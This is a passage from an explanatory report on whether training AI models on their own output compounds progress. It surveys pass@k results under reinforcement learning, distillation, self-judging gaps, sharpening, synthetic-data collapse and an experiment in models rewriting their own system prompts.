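If the cycle were compounding strongly across releases, it might show up in overall measures of progress. The Capabilities Index from the research organisation Epoch AI, which combines many tests into one scale, rose at a roughly steady rate from 2024 to September 2026. In a system card (a report on a model's tests) published that month, Anthropic found no sustained doubling of progress attributable to AI. Cunningham and colleagues, also writing that month, judged that feedback loops in AI development were not yet self-sustaining.

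These findings count against a large, sustained acceleration, but they don't rule out a smaller one. Anthropic's finding, for example, is compatible with AI raising the rate of progress by 20%. A feedback loop that needs more computers, people and outside data each year is not self-sustaining, but it can still contribute to progress.

Steady growth can have several causes. Suppose an index rises 15 points a year. Developers might achieve this by tripling their compute every year, with no contribution from the cycle. Or the cycle might contribute more each year while the other sources of progress contribute less.

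| Year | Points from compute, people and outside data | Points from models' own output | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 3 | 15 |
| 2 | 10 | 5 | 15 |
| 3 | 8 | 7 | 15 |

The index would look the same in both cases. Gains can also compound without accelerating, since rounds that each add the same number of points produce a straight line.

The same models' progress can also look linear or exponential depending on the scale. If every 15 points meant that a model could complete tasks twice as long, a steady rise in the index would mean exponential growth in task length.

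A controlled experiment would give a clearer answer. A developer could train two successors from the same base model with the same compute, using the predecessor's output for only one of them. It could then continue both lines for several generations, keeping their other data and budgets equal. If the line trained on its predecessors' output kept increasing its lead, the gains would be compounding. If its lead stopped growing after the first generation, Gwern's worry about a one-time gain would be correct.

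## Whether training adds ability or makes existing ability reliable

Training a model on its own selected output usually raises its accuracy on a single attempt, but researchers disagree about why. The model may have learned to solve new problems, or it may only have become more consistent on problems it already solved occasionally. The difference affects later rounds of training, because they can select only from solutions the model sometimes produces.

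Suppose a base model solves each of ten problems 10% of the time. Its pass@1 is 10%, but its pass@64 is 1 − 0.9^64, or 99.9%. After training, the model always solves six of the problems and never solves the other four, so its pass@1 and pass@64 are both 60%.

| Attempts per problem | Base model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.0% | 60% |
| 8 | 57.0% | 60% |
| 9 | 61.3% | 60% |
| 64 | 99.9% | 60% |

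The trained model is more useful to someone who wants one answer, but it solves fewer of the problems when given many attempts. If a developer starts another round of training from this model, sampling will produce no solutions to the other four problems.

### The crossing in real models

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) found this crossing in models trained by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. They tested Qwen2.5 models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, and Llama 3.1 8B, on six sets of mathematics problems. They allowed up to 128 attempts per problem on most of the easier sets and up to 1,024 on competition problems such as AIME 2024. They also tested two programming models and one model that answers questions about images.

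The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models overtook them after tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a set of science and mathematics questions, the 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 points ahead at 128 attempts.

Yue and colleagues also followed Qwen2.5-7B through training on 2,000 competition problems, and tested it on 821 new problems from the same source.

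| Training steps | Training problems, pass@1 | Training problems, pass@256 | New problems, pass@1 | New problems, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Over the first 150 training steps, pass@1 on new problems rose 14.9 points, while pass@256 fell only 0.8. Over the next 300 steps, pass@1 rose another 3.2 points and pass@256 fell another 4.4. Stopping after the first 150 steps would therefore have kept most of the gain in pass@1 and avoided most of the drop in pass@256.

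Training doesn't always narrow the range of problems a model can solve. Yue and colleagues compared six training algorithms, and three produced a pass@256 slightly above the base model's 69.1% on the new problems. The best reached 69.7%, too small a difference to count as a wider range.

The trained models mostly solved a subset of the problems that the base models solved. The 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 of the 30 AIME problems at least once. The trained model solved 19 of those 23 and no others. In a sample of about 50 programming problems, another trained model failed four that its base model had solved and solved one that its base model had not.

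Yue and colleagues suggest that pre-training both helps and limits exploration. There are far more possible texts than Go games, so a language model that started from random output would almost never earn a reward. Pre-training makes its attempts sensible enough that some succeed. It also makes unusual approaches rare, and most departures from what the model usually writes produce nonsense that earns no reward.

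Distillation from a stronger teacher instead widened the range of problems the model could solve. DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter Qwen student did clearly better than its base model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, at every number of attempts. The teacher's traces can include approaches that the base model would hardly ever try. But Yue and colleagues tested only this one distilled model, so their result does not establish how often distillation has this effect.

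### Longer training and ProRL

NVIDIA's ProRL project tested whether longer reinforcement learning can produce new abilities. Its paper argues that most experiments stop after a few hundred steps, before the model has explored enough. *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary* (2025) repeats this argument and proposes two stages of training, in which the range of problems a model can solve first shrinks and can later expand.

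ProRL started from DeepSeek's 1.5-billion-parameter student and used several measures to keep the model's attempts varied over a long training run, including regular resets of the reference copy in GRPO. *The Invisible Leash* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) then tested the trained model with thousands of attempts per question, and up to 16,384 on some puzzles. It counted the questions that both the starting model and the trained model solved at least once, those that only the trained model solved (gained), and those that only the starting model solved (lost).

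| Trained model | Solved by both | Gained | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProRL, version 1 (1.5 billion parameters) | 2,400 | 36 | 163 |
| ProRL, version 2 (1.5 billion) | 2,388 | 48 | 175 |
| AceReason-Nemotron (7 billion) | 2,715 | 28 | 56 |
| Skywork-OR1 (7 billion) | 2,685 | 26 | 86 |
| AceReason-Nemotron (14 billion) | 2,418 | 8 | 23 |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus (14 billion) | 2,474 | 16 | 23 |

Every model lost more questions than it gained, although each kept at least 93% of those that its starting model had solved.

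Some of these changes are due to chance. If a model has a one-in-1,000 chance of solving a question on each attempt, 1,000 attempts will include a correct one only 63% of the time. Comparing two identical models would then show an apparent gain on 23% of such questions and an apparent loss on another 23%. Chance adds equally to gains and losses, so it does not explain why the second version of ProRL lost 175 questions and gained 48.

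Results also differ greatly between tasks, which the totals don't show. On a hard graph-colouring puzzle, ProRL solved 96% of the questions in one attempt and the starting model solved 12%, but both solved all of them within 2,048 attempts. On a puzzle about counting legs, ProRL solved 28% with one attempt and the starting model solved 4%, but with 1,024 attempts ProRL solved 30% and the starting model solved 40%. On three other puzzles, including a different graph-colouring task, ProRL was still ahead at the largest number of attempts that Wu and colleagues show. Long training can therefore expand the set of questions a model can solve on some tasks while shrinking it overall.

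Wu and colleagues also tested checkpoints saved during training. On AIME 2025 and Minerva, reach rose partway through and then fell below its starting level. The two-stage account proposes the opposite order, so more training steps alone do not ensure that reach will expand.

Another of their experiments supports Yue and colleagues' finding about distillation. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the same dataset by fine-tuning on worked solutions and, separately, by reinforcement learning. Fine-tuning maintained or widened reach on all six tests, while reinforcement learning narrowed it on four. On Minerva, the reinforcement-learning model scored higher with one attempt per problem (40.8% versus 36.0%), but the fine-tuned model scored higher with 256 attempts (66.9% versus 55.2%).

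### Evidence from other tasks

The clearest case of training producing new solutions comes from an artificial task. In *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (2026), a model had to solve problems within 256 tokens, and the ordinary rule-by-rule solution to the harder problems did not fit. The pre-trained model could not practically solve the hardest group even with 1,024 attempts, but after reinforcement learning it solved them reliably within 16 attempts.

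The same experiment included rejection-sampling fine-tuning, which improved the model faster than reinforcement learning at first but then plateaued. Reinforcement learning was still improving the model when training ended. A method that copies successful attempts may therefore stop improving the model earlier than one that also learns from failures, at least on this task.

*KARL* (2026), which trains models to search for information over many steps, also reports that training added ability. After three rounds of reinforcement learning, the model did better with two attempts than its base model did with 16. But the comparison stops at 16 attempts, and the base models in Yue and colleagues' experiments often needed more than that to catch up.

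*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) found that reinforcement learning added almost no new ability on grade-school mathematics. It examined 29 GSM8K problems that Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B got wrong before reinforcement learning and right afterwards. The original model solved each problem at least once in 64 attempts, with an average success rate of 23.5% per attempt. In a separate run, short training mostly taught the required format. Another 2,000 steps raised accuracy from 30.0% to 40.8% when the scoring ignored format errors, so longer training also improved the answers themselves.

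These results suggest that how much ability reinforcement learning adds depends on what the model has already learned. Pre-training data includes a great deal of school mathematics, so reinforcement learning can add little there, but it can add more on a task that requires a method rarely found in that data.

### Whether lucky guesses explain the crossing

At large k, a model can get the right answer without being able to solve the problem. On AIME, which has 1,000 possible answers, a model that guessed at random would have a 64% chance of being right at least once in 1,024 attempts.

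In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) counted an attempt as correct only if both its reasoning and its final answer were correct. They compared Qwen2.5-32B with a version trained by reinforcement learning, and used an 8-billion-parameter reasoning model to judge the written steps. The trained version scored higher by this measure at every number of attempts up to 1,024.

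They also explain how a reward for right answers can improve reasoning. Suppose 20% of a model's attempts use sound reasoning. Sound attempts reach the right answer 90% of the time and unsound ones 10%. The average reward is 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.26, with a standard deviation of 0.44. The average GRPO advantage is then 1.46 for a sound attempt and −0.36 for an unsound one, so training makes sound reasoning more common.

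Yue and colleagues had anticipated the objection and read solutions by hand to check for lucky guesses. They looked at GSM8K problems that a model solved in fewer than 5% of attempts. The base model had at least one valid solution for 24 of 25 such problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. On AIME, the figures were five of six for the base model, excluding one unclear case, and four of six for the trained model. Lucky guesses were therefore uncommon on these problems, though the AIME sample is tiny.

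The crossing also appeared in programming, where a wrong program rarely passes every unit test by luck. Wen and colleagues cite a study in which a trained model instead kept its lead over 1,024 attempts, most clearly on recent programming problems.

Guessing probably makes the base models' reach in mathematics look greater than it is, but it doesn't explain all of that reach. The size of the effect depends partly on Wen and colleagues' judge, which they checked by hand on some solutions. If the judge rejected valid but untidy reasoning, it would disadvantage the base model, because reinforcement learning tends to make solutions more orderly.

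### How rare a solution must be to count as new

Wu and colleagues point out that a language model gives every possible text some probability, so it could in principle produce any correct solution. The practical question is whether it would do so in a realistic number of attempts.

Suppose a model solves a problem once in a million attempts. Its chance of solving the problem at least once in 1,024 attempts is about 0.1%. If training raises the success rate to 1%, its chance of solving it at least once in 64 attempts is about 47%. The model could already solve the problem before training, but so rarely that the ability is new for any practical purpose.

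For a developer planning another round, the relevant k is the number of samples per problem that the round will use. The rejection-sampling experiments described earlier mostly drew between 10 and 100 samples per problem, and some base models had already caught up with the trained models in that range. The developer could sample from both the trained and original models, since each may solve problems that the other misses.

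Yue, Wen and Wu tested models with at most 32 billion parameters. The balance between adding ability and making existing ability reliable may be different for frontier models, which have been trained with reinforcement learning for much longer and on a wider range of tasks.

### When the model judges its own answers

In the experiments on reach, the reward usually came from answer keys or unit tests. A model that judges its own answers lacks that outside check on its mistakes. The generation–verification gap of Song and colleagues, described earlier, measures how much a model can gain from judging itself.

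Let J(f) be the average accuracy of model f, and let J(f_w) be the accuracy of its output after filtering or reweighting by the judge's scores. The gap is

gap = J(f_w) − J(f).

Now let f′ be the student trained on the filtered output. The gain from the round is

J(f′) − J(f) = [J(f′) − J(f_w)] + [J(f_w) − J(f)].

The second bracket is the gap. The first is the difference between the student and the data it copies. If this difference is never larger than a distillation error ε, the first bracket is at least −ε, and therefore

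J(f′) − J(f) ≥ gap − ε.

For a single problem, the gap depends on three numbers. Let a be the model's accuracy, h the share of correct answers that the judge accepts, and m the share of wrong answers it accepts by mistake. After filtering, the accuracy is a·h / (a·h + (1 − a)·m), so

gap = a(1 − a)(h − m) / (a·h + (1 − a)·m).

If a is 40%, h is 75% and m is 25%, filtering raises accuracy to 66.7%, a gap of 26.7 points. The gap is zero if the judge accepts right and wrong answers equally often, and negative if it accepts wrong answers more often.

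### Why the gap closes before the model is always right

The formula also shows how a self-judging model can stop improving while it still makes many mistakes. Suppose a model starts at 40% accuracy on each of two problems. On problem A, it accepts 75% of correct answers and 25% of wrong ones. On problem B, a misconception reverses these rates. Assume that distillation is perfect and the judge doesn't change.

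| Round | Accuracy on A | Accuracy on B | Average pass@1 | Average pass@10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 40.0% | 40.0% | 40.0% | 99.4% |
| 1 | 66.7% | 18.2% | 42.4% | 93.3% |
| 2 | 85.7% | 6.9% | 46.3% | 75.5% |
| 3 | 94.7% | 2.4% | 48.6% | 60.8% |
| Limit | 100% | 0% | 50.0% | 50.0% |

Average accuracy rises in every round, but the model ends up always wrong on B. By then, all its attempts at a problem agree, so there is nothing left to select. The gap is zero, and pass@10 has fallen by almost half.

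In Song and colleagues' experiments on GSM8K, the gap likewise disappeared within a few rounds, and pass@k fell for large k. On the harder MATH problems, the gains ended after about four rounds. Song and colleagues suggest that the models failed to recognise rare correct answers and settled on wrong ones.

How a model judges answers affects how long the gains last. When Qwen-1.5 7B only labelled answers "correct" or "incorrect", the gap vanished after one round, but it lasted longer when the model wrote out its reasoning before judging. Combining several kinds of judgement also helped. For Qwen-2 72B, accepting only answers that passed three different checks gave a gap of 3.65 points, compared with 2.51 for the best single check.

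### Larger models and the relative gap

A strong model has fewer errors left to remove, so its gap can be small even if it judges answers well. Song and colleagues therefore also measure the relative gap, which divides the gain on each question by the room left for improvement and averages the results over questions. For example, a rise from 80% to 84% is a fifth of the possible gain, while a rise from 40% to 46% is a tenth.

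The table shows Qwen-2 models that scored their own GSM8K answers from 1 to 10, keeping those with a score of at least 8.

| Parameters | Accuracy before filtering | Gap | Relative gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 26.2% | 0.64 points | 1.6% |
| 1.5 billion | 48.8% | 2.78 points | 10.0% |
| 7 billion | 76.4% | 1.97 points | 13.7% |
| 72 billion | 81.7% | 2.08 points | 14.3% |

The relative gap grew roughly in proportion to the logarithm of pre-training compute, while the absolute gap showed no clear trend. This pattern held only for some ways of judging and did not appear consistently in models that had already been post-trained. Larger models achieved a larger share of the remaining possible improvement in a round, but they did not keep improving for more rounds.

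Models can fail to benefit from checking their own answers even when a task is easy to check in principle. Checking a completed 4-by-4 Sudoku grid only requires looking for repeated numbers, yet Qwen-2 models with up to 7 billion parameters gained almost nothing from judging their own grids. The 72-billion-parameter model solved 8.8% of the puzzles, and using its own judgments to filter its answers raised this to 25.8%. Song and colleagues think the smaller models' training data included examples of people checking mathematics but not Sudoku.

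### Recognising facts without being able to recall them

Song and colleagues explained the tiny gaps on trivia questions, mentioned earlier, by assuming that a model needs the same knowledge to check a fact as to state it.

*The Future of Facts* (Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre, 2026) shows that this is not always true. Eight models were taught invented facts, such as the cure for an imaginary disease, and tested throughout training. They learned to recognise the right answer before they could produce it. When training continued on unrelated facts, they retained the ability to recognise answers better than the ability to produce them. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash showed a similar pattern with real events, such as old basketball scores that they could recognise but not recall.

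The two results measure different things. Davidson and colleagues gave the models a correct answer or a plausible wrong one to check. In a self-training loop, the model can check only answers it wrote itself, so if it cannot recall the right one, there is no correct answer to select. Its own mistakes may also be harder to reject, because it already assigns those answers the highest probability. A developer might make better use of the model's ability to check answers by supplying possible answers from elsewhere, such as search results.

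Models can also fail to recognize wrong answers. When Davidson and colleagues taught the models a new answer to replace an old one, the models gave the new answer but accepted both when asked to check them. A model that judged its own training data could therefore accept outdated facts.

### Sharpening

A model can also select answers without a separate judgement, by preferring those to which it gives the highest probability. *Self-Improvement in Language Models* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) analyses this case and calls the effect "sharpening", because training concentrates the model's probability on answers that were already likely.

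Suppose a model gives one of three responses, with probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. A developer draws many samples and trains the model on the most probable response. With perfect distillation, the model then always gives that response. Accuracy rises from 50% to 100% if that response is correct, but falls from 30% to zero if the second response is the correct one.

Huang and colleagues prove that fine-tuning on selected samples is the best possible method under certain conditions. One condition is coverage, meaning the model must already produce good responses often enough for sampling to find them. If a response has a probability of one in 10,000, a developer needs about 10,000 samples to have a good chance of seeing it.

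Sharpening is still distillation, since the student gives in one attempt an answer that previously took many samples to select. The gains stop once the student always gives that answer, because further sampling then finds nothing better. The earlier STaR results for Qwen-3-8B fit this account, since they improved with one sample but not with voting.

### Collapse on synthetic data

Sharpening at least selects some answers over others. Training repeatedly on unselected output can make a model worse, as Song and colleagues note in discussing earlier work on synthetic (model-generated) text.

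Sampling causes part of the damage. If 1% of a model's solutions to a certain kind of problem use a particular method, a training set of 100 solutions has a 37% chance of containing no example of it. A student that exactly copied a set without the method would never use it, and so could not pass it on to the next student. Some rare methods disappear in each round, and nothing in the process brings them back. Mistakes can also build up, as they did when Lee and colleagues trained on unfiltered arithmetic.

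A reliable verifier prevents much of this by removing wrong answers before they become training data, but it does not replace rare solutions that the sampling missed. Developers can limit that loss by keeping earlier data, including text written by people, or by starting each round from the original model, as STaR and ReST-EM do.

### What an outside verifier changes

Checking responses against an answer key corrects the main fault of a self-judging loop. In the sharpening example, the loop would then select the correct response, even though the model gives it a probability of 0.3 and the wrong one 0.5. In the two-problem example, the loop would reject the wrong answers to problem B, which would raise accuracy on that problem too.

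Song and colleagues tested this with Qwen-1.5 7B on GSM8K. Pass@k no longer fell over successive rounds when they used the true answers as the filter, but it still fell when they used Qwen-1.5 72B as the judge, because the larger model accepted some wrong answers and the student learned to repeat them. The stronger judge widened the gap in a single round, so it can increase the gain without preventing the loss of variety.

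Yue and colleagues' models could solve a narrower range of problems after training, even though the training used correct answers. The tasks and the amount of training may explain why this result differs from Song and colleagues'. Yue and colleagues trained on competition problems for hundreds of steps, while Song and colleagues ran a few rounds on school problems. An answer key keeps wrong answers out of the data, but it doesn't make the model try different methods. As training strengthens the methods that solve most problems, the model probably becomes less likely to try the unusual ones that a few problems need.

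An answer key cannot help select a correct solution that the model never writes. STaR and ReST-EM had answer keys, but their performance on medical questions still declined within five rounds. The arithmetic and proof experiments kept improving for longer by adding harder problems.

### Tasks without exact answers

Davidson and colleagues describe a separate kind of generation–verification gap for work that has no answer key, such as an essay or a design. A person can recognise great writing without being able to produce it, and language models sometimes prefer a stronger model's output to their own without being able to match it. This suggests that models' judgement could guide some improvement, but nobody can measure the result as exactly as in mathematics.

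Deciding when to stop is also difficult. In *When LLMs Modify Themselves*, Stroganov (2026) let six models repeatedly rewrite their own system prompts, the instructions a model reads before each conversation. Each model tested its new prompt in trial conversations, judged the results, and either continued or declared that it had finished. The experiment changed only the prompts, not the models' weights.

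Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 marked the work as finished in all 18 of their runs. GPT-4o did so in only one of nine, and in a run that Stroganov extended, it was still adding instructions at the 101st version. The choice of judging model was a better predictor of when the process stopped than the goal Stroganov had set. A model's decision to continue is therefore poor evidence that another round would help, and a developer would need an outside measure of quality to tell whether the changes were improvements.
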